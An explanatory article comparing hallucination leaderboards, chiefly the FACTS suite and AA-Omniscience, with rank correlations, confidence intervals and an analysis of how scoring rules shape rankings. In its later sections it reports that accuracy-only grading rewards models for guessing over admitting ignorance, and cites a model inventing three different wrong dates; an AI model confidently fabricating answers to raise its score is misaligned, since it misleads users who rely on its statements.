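# Why hallucination leaderboards rank the same language models differently

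## What do hallucination leaderboards test, and how are two rankings compared?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even when they get facts wrong. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model states something false, or something that the source it is supposed to use does not support. A hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by how rarely they hallucinate, based on their graded answers to the same test.

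These tables often disagree. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports the scores of 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on four tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 came 14th when it had to answer from a supplied document, but 4th on short questions that it had to answer from memory. Someone choosing a model would therefore either avoid o3 or consider it one of the more reliable models on the market, depending on which of the two results they saw.

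### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer can fail either of two standards. Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source, whether or not the source is true, while factuality is agreement with real-world facts. Most documents are largely accurate, so the two usually coincide and are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness and factual accuracy can differ when the source is wrong or incomplete. For example, a model might be told to summarize a travel leaflet using nothing else, and the leaflet might contain the sentence "Kilimanjaro, at 5,895 metres, is the highest mountain in Kenya". If the model writes that Kilimanjaro is a volcano, the sentence is true but unfaithful, because the leaflet doesn't mention volcanoes. If it writes that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya, the sentence is faithful but false, because the mountain is in Tanzania. A grader who has only the leaflet will reject the claim about the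 volcano and accept the one about Kenya, while a grader who checks an atlas instead will do the opposite.

Some tests create this conflict on purpose. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) includes NQ-Swap, which takes questions whose answers appear in an accompanying document and replaces the correct answer in the document with a random name or place of the same type. A model scores a point for repeating the replacement and gets none if it gives the real answer from memory.

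Hong and colleagues averaged their tests into one faithfulness score and one factuality score, and found that a change to a model can raise one while lowering the other. Training Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow instructions raised its faithfulness score from 38.6 to 43.3 but lowered its factuality score from 55.4 to 50.7. This trade-off is not inevitable, since a different tuned version of the same model scored higher than the original on both.

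Researchers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. Suppose a user asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers Tokyo because its training data ends in September 2023. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. The distinction has some merit, because making things up and being out of date need different fixes. But outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it. Leaderboards mostly count anything false or unsupported as a hallucination, and only that broad definition covers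 them all.

### Four kinds of task

In grounded summarization, a model receives a document and a request, and is told to rely only on the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,719 such prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The requests include questions and rewriting as well as summaries. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. An evasive answer also fails, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when the user wanted the reasons for a fall in revenue. Other language models, called judge models, grade the answers. Jacovi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a model tends to rate its own output more highly. By December 2025, Cheng and colleagues had switched to two newer judges, from Google and OpenAI. Other researchers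 use a classifier, a smaller program that scores how well each summary agrees with the source. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) counts a summary as accurate if a classifier named HHEM scores it above 0.5, rather than failing it for a single unsupported claim.

Closed-book questions come with no document and no search tool. The model receives a short question with one correct answer, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, and any answer that does not match the key is an error. Cheng and colleagues used 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and kept only those that five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had all failed to answer. One judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each answer with the key three times, and the score is the average. Leaderboards differ in how they treat a model that declines to answer. Google DeepMind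 describes SimpleQA Verified, a similar test, as a set of 1,000 prompts that fixes faulty labels and repeated questions in an earlier OpenAI test. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for every evaluation so that no model can have memorized the answers.

For long-form writing, the model receives little more than a subject, such as a person's name, and writes several paragraphs from memory. Because a biography can't be checked against a one-line answer key, the usual method is to split the text into atomic facts, each a single checkable claim, and have a judge model or another program compare each one with a reference such as Wikipedia. A claim that the reference does not support counts as an error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that the splitting determines which claims count, and therefore the total that the errors are divided by. A biography with 20 claims, two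 of them errors, has a hallucination rate of 10%. If a coarser splitter finds only ten claims in the same text, and the two errors fall in separate claims, the rate is 20%. Under the one-strike rule of the FACTS grounding test, the whole biography would fail.

Some tests ask a model to write academic text with references. The most basic error is citing a work that was never published, which can in principle be detected with a library catalogue and no judge model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports such a check on ten models, in which the fabricated share of all references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate and produced 3,555 references, while eight of the ten models each produced between 5,393 and 9,117 from identical prompts. A model could do well on this measure by citing few works, all of them famous. Checking whether references exist also misses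 real ones that do not support the sentences they follow.

A grounded score of 70% and a closed-book score of 70% therefore mean different things. Belikova and Rykov argue that scores for programs that detect hallucinations are comparable across two tests only if the tests check for the same errors, in the same units, with compatible labels, metrics and examples. The same argument applies to scores for the models themselves. One can still, however, compare the order in which two tests rank the same models.

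### Two measures of agreement between rankings

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that a model's place in one ranking helps little in guessing its place in the other. The two common versions, named after the statisticians Charles Spearman and Maurice Kendall, use only the ranks.

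The table below shows invented accuracies for five hypothetical models on a grounded test and a closed-book test. The last two columns show d, the difference between each model's two ranks, and d².

| Model | Grounded score | Grounded rank | Closed-book score | Closed-book rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 91% | 1 | 42% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Birch | 88% | 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 80% | 3 | 18% | 5 | −2 | 4 |
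| Dogwood | 74% | 4 | 33% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Elm | 70% | 5 | 29% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho works from the distances. For n models without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × sum(d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 8 and n is 5, so rho = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. (When models tie, the usual practice is to give them the average of the ranks they share and to compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks.)

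Kendall's tau ignores distances and counts pairs. A pair of models is concordant if both tests put the same one ahead, and discordant if they do not. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Five models make ten pairs. The two tests rank three pairs in opposite orders (Alder and Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, Cedar and Elm) and the other seven in the same order, so tau = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Unlike rho, tau has a simple interpretation. A tau of 0.4 means that two models picked at random have a 70% chance of being ranked in the same order on both tests.

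Rho is more sensitive than tau to one model that moves a long way, because it squares the differences in rank. Suppose Alder ranked first on the grounded test and last on the closed-book one, while the other four models kept their order and each moved up a place. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so rho falls to 0. Alder's four pairs are discordant and the remaining six are concordant, so tau is 0.2. A rho from one study and a tau from another are therefore not on the same scale, and a reader should not compare them directly.

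Research on language models already uses both measures. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), for example, uses tau to find how many repeated trials a scoring method needs before its ranking of models stabilizes. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares the hallucination ranking of an existing leaderboard, aiXamine, with one from newly generated hallucination tests. Of 190 pairs of models, the number that 20 models would form, 77.9% were concordant, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.56 if no models tied. The top four models kept their places, but the average model moved 3.5 places and one moved 9.

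### Why 10 to 20 models leave a wide margin of error

Two leaderboards can be compared only on the models that appear in both, often between 10 and 20. With so few models, chance alone can produce a fairly high correlation. The five models in the invented example can be ranked in 120 orders, and 21 of those give a rho of 0.6 or higher. A random closed-book ranking would therefore match the grounded ranking at least that well about one time in six.

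For larger sets there is a formula. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, treat the cases in hand, here the models, as a sample from a larger population and give a confidence interval for the correlation in that population. The calculation has three steps. One stretches rho with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that makes its sampling error roughly symmetrical. One then adds and subtracts a margin, which for a 95% interval is

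1.96 × √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3)),

and finally converts both ends back with the hyperbolic tangent. The number of models sits under a square root, so halving the margin takes roughly four times as many.

Say that two leaderboards share some models and the observed rho is 0.5. Putting different values of n into the formula gives these intervals:

| Shared models | 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.23 to 0.87 |
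| 15 | −0.05 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.78 |
| 111 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 15 models, the same result could come from two tests whose rankings are unrelated or from two that rank models almost alike. Bonett and Wright calculate that an interval 0.3 wide requires 111 cases at this level of correlation, and few leaderboards include that many models, let alone have that many in common. Strong agreement is easier to establish. A rho of 0.9 among 15 models gives an interval from about 0.66 to 0.97, which rules out unrelated rankings. Kendall's tau has its own version of the formula, which gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.74 for the *SSP-Bench* comparison.

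Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Bonett and Wright ran their simulations for rho on samples of 20 or more, so the rows for 10 and 15 models are rough guides. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. The 15 models in the FACTS results come from four companies, with six from OpenAI, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that hallucination patterns clustered more by model family than by whether a model had gone through extra tuning. Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, but nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

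None of this makes a single model's rank doubtful, because that depends on the number of questions, not the number of models. On the grounded FACTS test, o3 scored 36.2%, give or take 2.2 points. The next model above it scored 43.1% and the only one below it scored 29.3%, so its 14th place is fairly secure. Its 4th place on the closed-book questions is less secure, because the models ranked 3rd and 5th were each within 1.5 points of it, but 3rd or 5th place would still be in the top third.

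## How far do rankings diverge when the same models take four factuality tests?

The gap between o3's 4th and 14th places could be peculiar to that model. Checking this requires scores for many models on the same tests. Separate leaderboards seldom offer that, because they cover different models or versions, run months apart with different settings. The FACTS suite avoids most of these problems. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, published it in December 2025 with results for 15 models on four tests, named Grounding, Parametric, Search and Multimodal. Each score is an accuracy, the percentage of responses that pass. The overall FACTS score is the simple average of the four, and different weights could change the ranking.

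### What counts as a correct response

Grounding is the test that supplies a document, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. Its two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, also fail evasive responses, because a model could otherwise avoid unsupported claims by writing very little. Cheng and colleagues publish only each model's combined score, so it is unclear whether o3 came 14th because it made unsupported claims or because its responses were too vague.

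Parametric is a closed-book test named after a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The team drew the questions from topics that many users have shown an interest in, but picked the least common of those topics. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an old American television series. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for cases it cannot settle. Only correct responses count towards accuracy, so not attempting an answer scores no better than giving an incorrect one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under this rule, so they also report how often each model hedged (did not attempt an answer) and its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

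Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several lookups, such as which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. All models use the same search engine, Brave, so the quality of a company's own search engine doesn't affect the results. Another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each answer with the answer key. Hedged answers get no credit here either, which lowers the scores of Anthropic's Claude models in particular. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 88.9% of the questions it attempted, the second-highest rate among the 15 models, but it left 26.9% unattempted and came 11th.

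Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. For each one, human annotators wrote a list of facts and marked the essential ones. A response passes if it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the artist's signature as white, when the list had it as black. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 covered the essential facts about equally often (57.8% and 58.3% of the time), but only 32.0% of Grok 4's responses were free of contradictions, compared with 65.0% of GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 finished 4th and Grok 4 finished 14th.

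All four scores measure how often a model gives a complete and correct response, not how often it hallucinates. A model can lose points on any of them without stating anything false.

### Grounding against Parametric

The table below gives the scores in percent, with each model's rank in brackets. Google makes the Gemini models, OpenAI the GPT and "o" models, Anthropic the Claude models and xAI the Grok models. The last two columns show d (the Grounding rank minus the Parametric rank) and d².

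| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 46.9 (1) | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 41.0 (6) | −7 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 44.1 (3) | −2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 46.1 (2) | 3 | 9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 39.2 (9) | −5 | 25 |
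| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) | 31.1 (12) | −5 | 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 41.5 (5) | −7 | 49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) | 28.6 (13) | −5 | 25 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) | 33.1 (11) | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 25.7 (14) | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) | 41.8 (4) | 4 | 16 |
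| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) | 40.1 (7) | 6 | 36 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) | 17.7 (15) | −2 | 4 |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 39.9 (8) | 10 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) | 34.5 (10) | 3 | 9 |

Cheng and colleagues do not report rank correlations. Those that follow are not their results but new arithmetic on their published scores. No models tie in any column, so the simple formula for Spearman's rho applies. The squared differences add up to 402, and with 15 models

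rho = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × 224) = 1 − 2412/3360 ≈ 0.28.

The inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.28 is about 0.29, and the margin for a 95% interval is 1.96 × √(1.04/12), or about 0.58. Converting both ends back to correlations gives an interval from −0.28 to 0.70. The two rankings could therefore be unrelated or agree fairly well, but they are very unlikely to match almost perfectly.

A correlation of 0.28 is weak in practical terms. Models move an average of 4.5 places between the Grounding and Parametric rankings, compared with an expected 5.0 if one ranking were a random shuffle of the other. Of the 105 pairs of models, 62 appear in the same order on both tests, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.18. Someone who used the Grounding ranking to guess which of two models had the better memory for facts would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

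### The other five pairs

The next table shows the same calculation for every pair of tests. Its last column leaves out Google's three models and reranks the other 12, because Google built the suite and has the two highest overall scores on it (Gemini 3 Pro at 68.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1, with GPT-5 third at 61.8).

| Pair of tests | Sum of d² | rho | 95% interval | rho without Google's models |
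|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and Parametric | 402 | 0.28 | −0.28 to 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Grounding and Search | 538 | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Parametric and Search | 430 | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Grounding and Multimodal | 260 | 0.54 | −0.01 to 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Parametric and Multimodal | 258 | 0.54 | 0.00 to 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Search and Multimodal | 616 | −0.10 | −0.58 to 0.44 | −0.07 |

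The tests disagree on more than o3. Across all 15 models, the correlation between any two tests is below 0.6, and every interval extends to zero or below. All the intervals end below 0.85, so none of these tests could replace another.

Which tests agree best is much less certain. Parametric has a correlation of 0.54 with Multimodal and 0.23 with Search, but the two intervals overlap over most of their length. A closer link with Multimodal is plausible, because identifying a butterfly's genus from a photograph takes memorized knowledge as well as eyesight. Removing Google's three models leaves the correlations generally weak but changes their order. Parametric's correlations with Multimodal and Search become nearly the same (0.31 and 0.32), and the correlation between Grounding and Search goes from the second-lowest of the six to the highest.

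The last column also bears on Google's conflict of interest. According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle runs the tests and holds the private questions, which make up about half of the total. This stops other developers from training on those questions, but it does not make the suite independent of Google, and the paper's contributors all work for Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud or Kaggle. If all four tests favoured Gemini models, the same models would rank near the top each time, which would raise the correlations. Such favouritism therefore cannot explain why the correlations are low. It might explain part of the agreement that does exist, since the small positive correlation between Grounding and Parametric disappears when Google's models are excluded.

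### Three models that change places

o3 comes 4th at recalling facts (Parametric), 4th at finding them online, 8th on a third test and 14th at keeping to a document (Grounding). OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, from the same series, came last on Grounding, but the company's GPT-5 came 3rd, so not all OpenAI models share this weakness. o3 has a large influence on the correlation between Grounding and Parametric, because its ten-place gap contributes 100 to the total squared rank difference of 402. Without o3, rho rises to 0.41 for the other 14 models, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

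Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite pattern, ranking 2nd on Grounding, 9th on Parametric and last on Search. Going by these rankings, a buyer would shortlist it for summarizing company reports but reject it as a research assistant with web access.

The design of the tests probably exaggerates the contrast, though. Cheng and colleagues removed from Search every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The other models may still know some of the remaining answers from memory, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has to find practically all of them. The filter may also have lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came 13th, if the two models learned much the same facts in training. It did not stop Gemini 3 Pro from coming first. The squared rank differences between Grounding and Search add up to 538, and the two Gemini 2.5 models account for 313 of that total, so the correlation of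 0.04 between the tests depends heavily on them. For nine of the 15 models, the ranks on the two tests differ by three places or fewer.

On Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash may instead have had an advantage, because it is one of the two judges and so helped grade itself. It would have to lose 7.8 points to drop out of the top four. Because the score averages the two judges, bias could account for that many points only if Gemini 2.5 Flash scored itself about 16 points too high. A smaller bias could easily change the order of 2nd to 4th place, which are only 0.9 points apart.

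GPT-5 mini came 7th on Grounding, 7th on Search and 5th on Multimodal, but 14th on Parametric. The scoring rule explains most of this drop. The model declined to answer 67.6% of the Parametric questions and got 49.6% of the rest right, which would put it 7th if only attempted questions counted. It did very well for a reader who cares mainly about false statements. It answered roughly 16% of all questions wrongly, the lowest share of any model, and Gemini 3 Pro was next at about 22%.

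Hedging explains little of the wider disagreement between Grounding and Parametric. If all 15 models are ranked on Parametric by their accuracy on attempted questions instead, the correlation with Grounding rises only from 0.28 to 0.34. GPT-5 mini then has the same rank on both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to 13th on Parametric, 11 places below its Grounding rank, and o3's two ranks are still nine places apart.

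### How much weight 15 models can bear

Models from the same company tend to move together in these rankings. Three of the four Claude models drop five places from Grounding to Parametric, and the two Grok models take the last two places on Multimodal. If a single decision in Anthropic's training caused the Claude pattern, the calculation counts its effect three times, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

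The correlations also depend on which models are included. Cheng and colleagues report only on commercial models, most of them among the strongest their makers offered in 2025. Adding much weaker models would probably raise all six correlations, since a very weak model would likely finish near the bottom on every test. The figures are therefore most useful for choosing between leading commercial products, and are a poor guide to how the tests would rank all language models.

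Some of the ranks rest on small differences. Scores span 60 points on Parametric, from 15.8% to 76.4%, but only 24 points on Search, where the models ranked 7th to 13th are within 4 points of each other. Each Search score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so a new set of similar questions could reorder that middle group. Chance reordering tends to weaken correlations between tests.

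The Grounding judges are another source of error. When the team compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed on 79%, the share the human raters passed, but would have caught no failures. The team sensibly chose its judges on a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures, but these results show how hard it is for a judge model to spot an unsupported claim in a long response. The panel no longer includes an Anthropic model, so Google and OpenAI models also grade their competitors' work.

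The published results give two different Search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 74.5% in the main table and 69.8% in the detailed table. Only the lower score fits the model's hedging rate and its accuracy on attempted questions. Using it would make Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus swap 5th and 6th place, and would change no correlation by more than about 0.02.

### New versions and new leaders

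Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these difficulties. In its announcement, Google DeepMind highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But the Grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, a change larger than the margin of error on either score, and the Multimodal score barely changed. The newer model was therefore much better at recalling and finding facts but worse at keeping to a supplied document, which matters for tasks such as summarizing contracts.

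The newer GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all four tests, with a drop of almost 20 points on Grounding. This could be a real decline or a difference in settings, such as how long each model could reason before answering. The entry names don't show which, because only one of the 15, Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking, includes a setting.

By 25 March 2026, three of the four tests had a new leader. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, lists GPT-5.2 first on Grounding (76.17%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Parametric (78.93%) and Search (85.56%). Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Multimodal, now among 21 models. The newsletter gives only the leaders' scores, which are too few to calculate new correlations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the highest overall average, 67.71%, which was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% in December. Kaggle's table may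 have left out the older model by March or scored it differently, so the March and December figures may not be strictly comparable.

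## How can one knowledge test produce three different rankings?

GPT-5 mini ranked low on the closed-book FACTS test mostly because the scoring rule gives no credit for declining to answer. The effect of such rules is easy to study in AA-Omniscience, a different closed-book test, because the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes three rankings from the same graded answers.

### Questions and grades

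The original version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues concede that this could favour models from the GPT-5 family.

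The team wanted questions that only an expert could answer. One question is about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A judge model gives each response one of four grades. For this question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct (right, but not precise enough) and 28.0 is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the judge grades the reply "not attempted", which counts as an abstention. The models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

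In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, then corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so a drop between the two versions doesn't by itself show that a model got worse.

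### Three leaders from one set of answers

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100.

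Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 87.5% | 25 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 18% | 35 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 76 | 20% | 5% | 16 |

Model A ranks first on accuracy, B on net score and C on hallucination rate. The rankings by accuracy and by hallucination rate are exact opposites (a rank correlation of −1), even though both are calculated from the same grades.

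Any two of the measures determine the third, because

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

For A, that is 60 − 0.875 × 40 = 25. The formula is useful because real leaderboards often highlight only one or two figures per model.

The next table shows the real leader on each measure at five dates. The last row uses version 1.1.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest net score |
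|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| 18 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5, 43 |
| 5 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| 1 November 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

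At launch, GPT-5 matched Grok 4's 39% accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, got only 16% of the questions right but finished above GPT-5 on net score, with a hallucination rate of 26% according to the paper. (The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives both 26% and 28%.) The net score leader also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

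The leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard of 1 November closely resemble the invented models. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not in the top three on net score. With so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly to miss the top three.

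The measures can agree on first place. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 18 August, Claude Fable 5 led on both accuracy and net score. Its accuracy was four points higher than the next model's, enough to offset a fair number of wrong answers.

### What a hallucination rate of 88% means

Soon after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on net score with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. This rate is the share of false answers among all false answers, partial answers and abstentions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described it as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would be 100% for every model.

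Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 47%. About 41% of all its responses were therefore wrong, which is high even for questions picked for their difficulty, but less than half the published rate of 88%.

The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. A user can't tell in advance which questions those are, so the rate is not the chance of getting a wrong answer. The invented model A has a rate of 87.5%, but it gives wrong answers to 35% of all questions and to 37% of the questions it attempts (35 out of 95). Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

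The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 20 of the 45 questions on which it abstained. It now gets 65 right, still gets 10 wrong and abstains on 25, so its rate rises from 18% to 29% (10 out of 35). Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model didn't answer correctly, and a model that knows more is left with harder ones.

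At the other extreme, a model can get a very low rate by hardly answering anything. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 5 September. Such a small model is very unlikely to have known most of the answers, so it must have abstained on nearly everything it didn't know. That is honest, but few people would want to use the model as a reference work.

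But the hallucination rate captures something that accuracy misses. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so knowing more facts and knowing when not to answer seem to be partly separate abilities. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku could work well with a search tool, because admitting ignorance should trigger a search. The test supplies no documents, so it doesn't measure whether such a model would keep to one.

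### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading language models encourages them to make things up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper starts with a school exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from a blank. Guessing has a higher expected score than leaving a blank whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

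A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on accuracy than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure, because some of the guesses will be right. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an "I don't know" could still score lower on its grading scale than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

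Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, and would rather change how the main benchmarks for coding, mathematics and general knowledge are scored. As long as those benchmarks reward guessing, a model trained to admit ignorance will fall behind on most of the tables that customers look at.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it can't establish how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this incentive. Results from AA-Omniscience fit the theory. At launch, 35 of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% right and all were told to say when they didn't know. But the models may have been overconfident rather than guessing. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples looks more like guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.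 It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

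q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues published don't mention this threshold. A model that answers only when it is 80% confident follows them just as well as one that answers at 55%, but it will have a lower net score. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the threshold is unstated, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right. If the threshold were stated, one model could adapt to it and rank first whatever it was.

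### How much should a wrong answer cost?

Any penalty is a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A pharmacist looking up a dose would rather have no answer than a wrong one, while someone stuck on a crossword loses little by trying a bad suggestion. Artificial Analysis makes a similar distinction in its launch announcement, which says that a failed attempt can be useful in coding but that a model should never make up a fact. Plain accuracy isn't a neutral alternative to the company's choice, because it sets the penalty at zero. That treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, and few users of a reference tool would agree.

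The size of the penalty can change which model ranks first. If a wrong answer loses k points, the invented models score 60 − 35k, 45 − 10k and 20 − 4k. A leads for any penalty below 0.6, B between 0.6 and about 4.2, and C above that. With the penalty of 9 that goes with a 90% threshold, all three score below zero, so a model that never answers would rank above them.

Jackson and colleagues ran into this last problem with their own rule. A model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked 4th of the 36 models at launch. No real model did this, and by late 2026 a score of 0 was far from the top. Still, they suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point.

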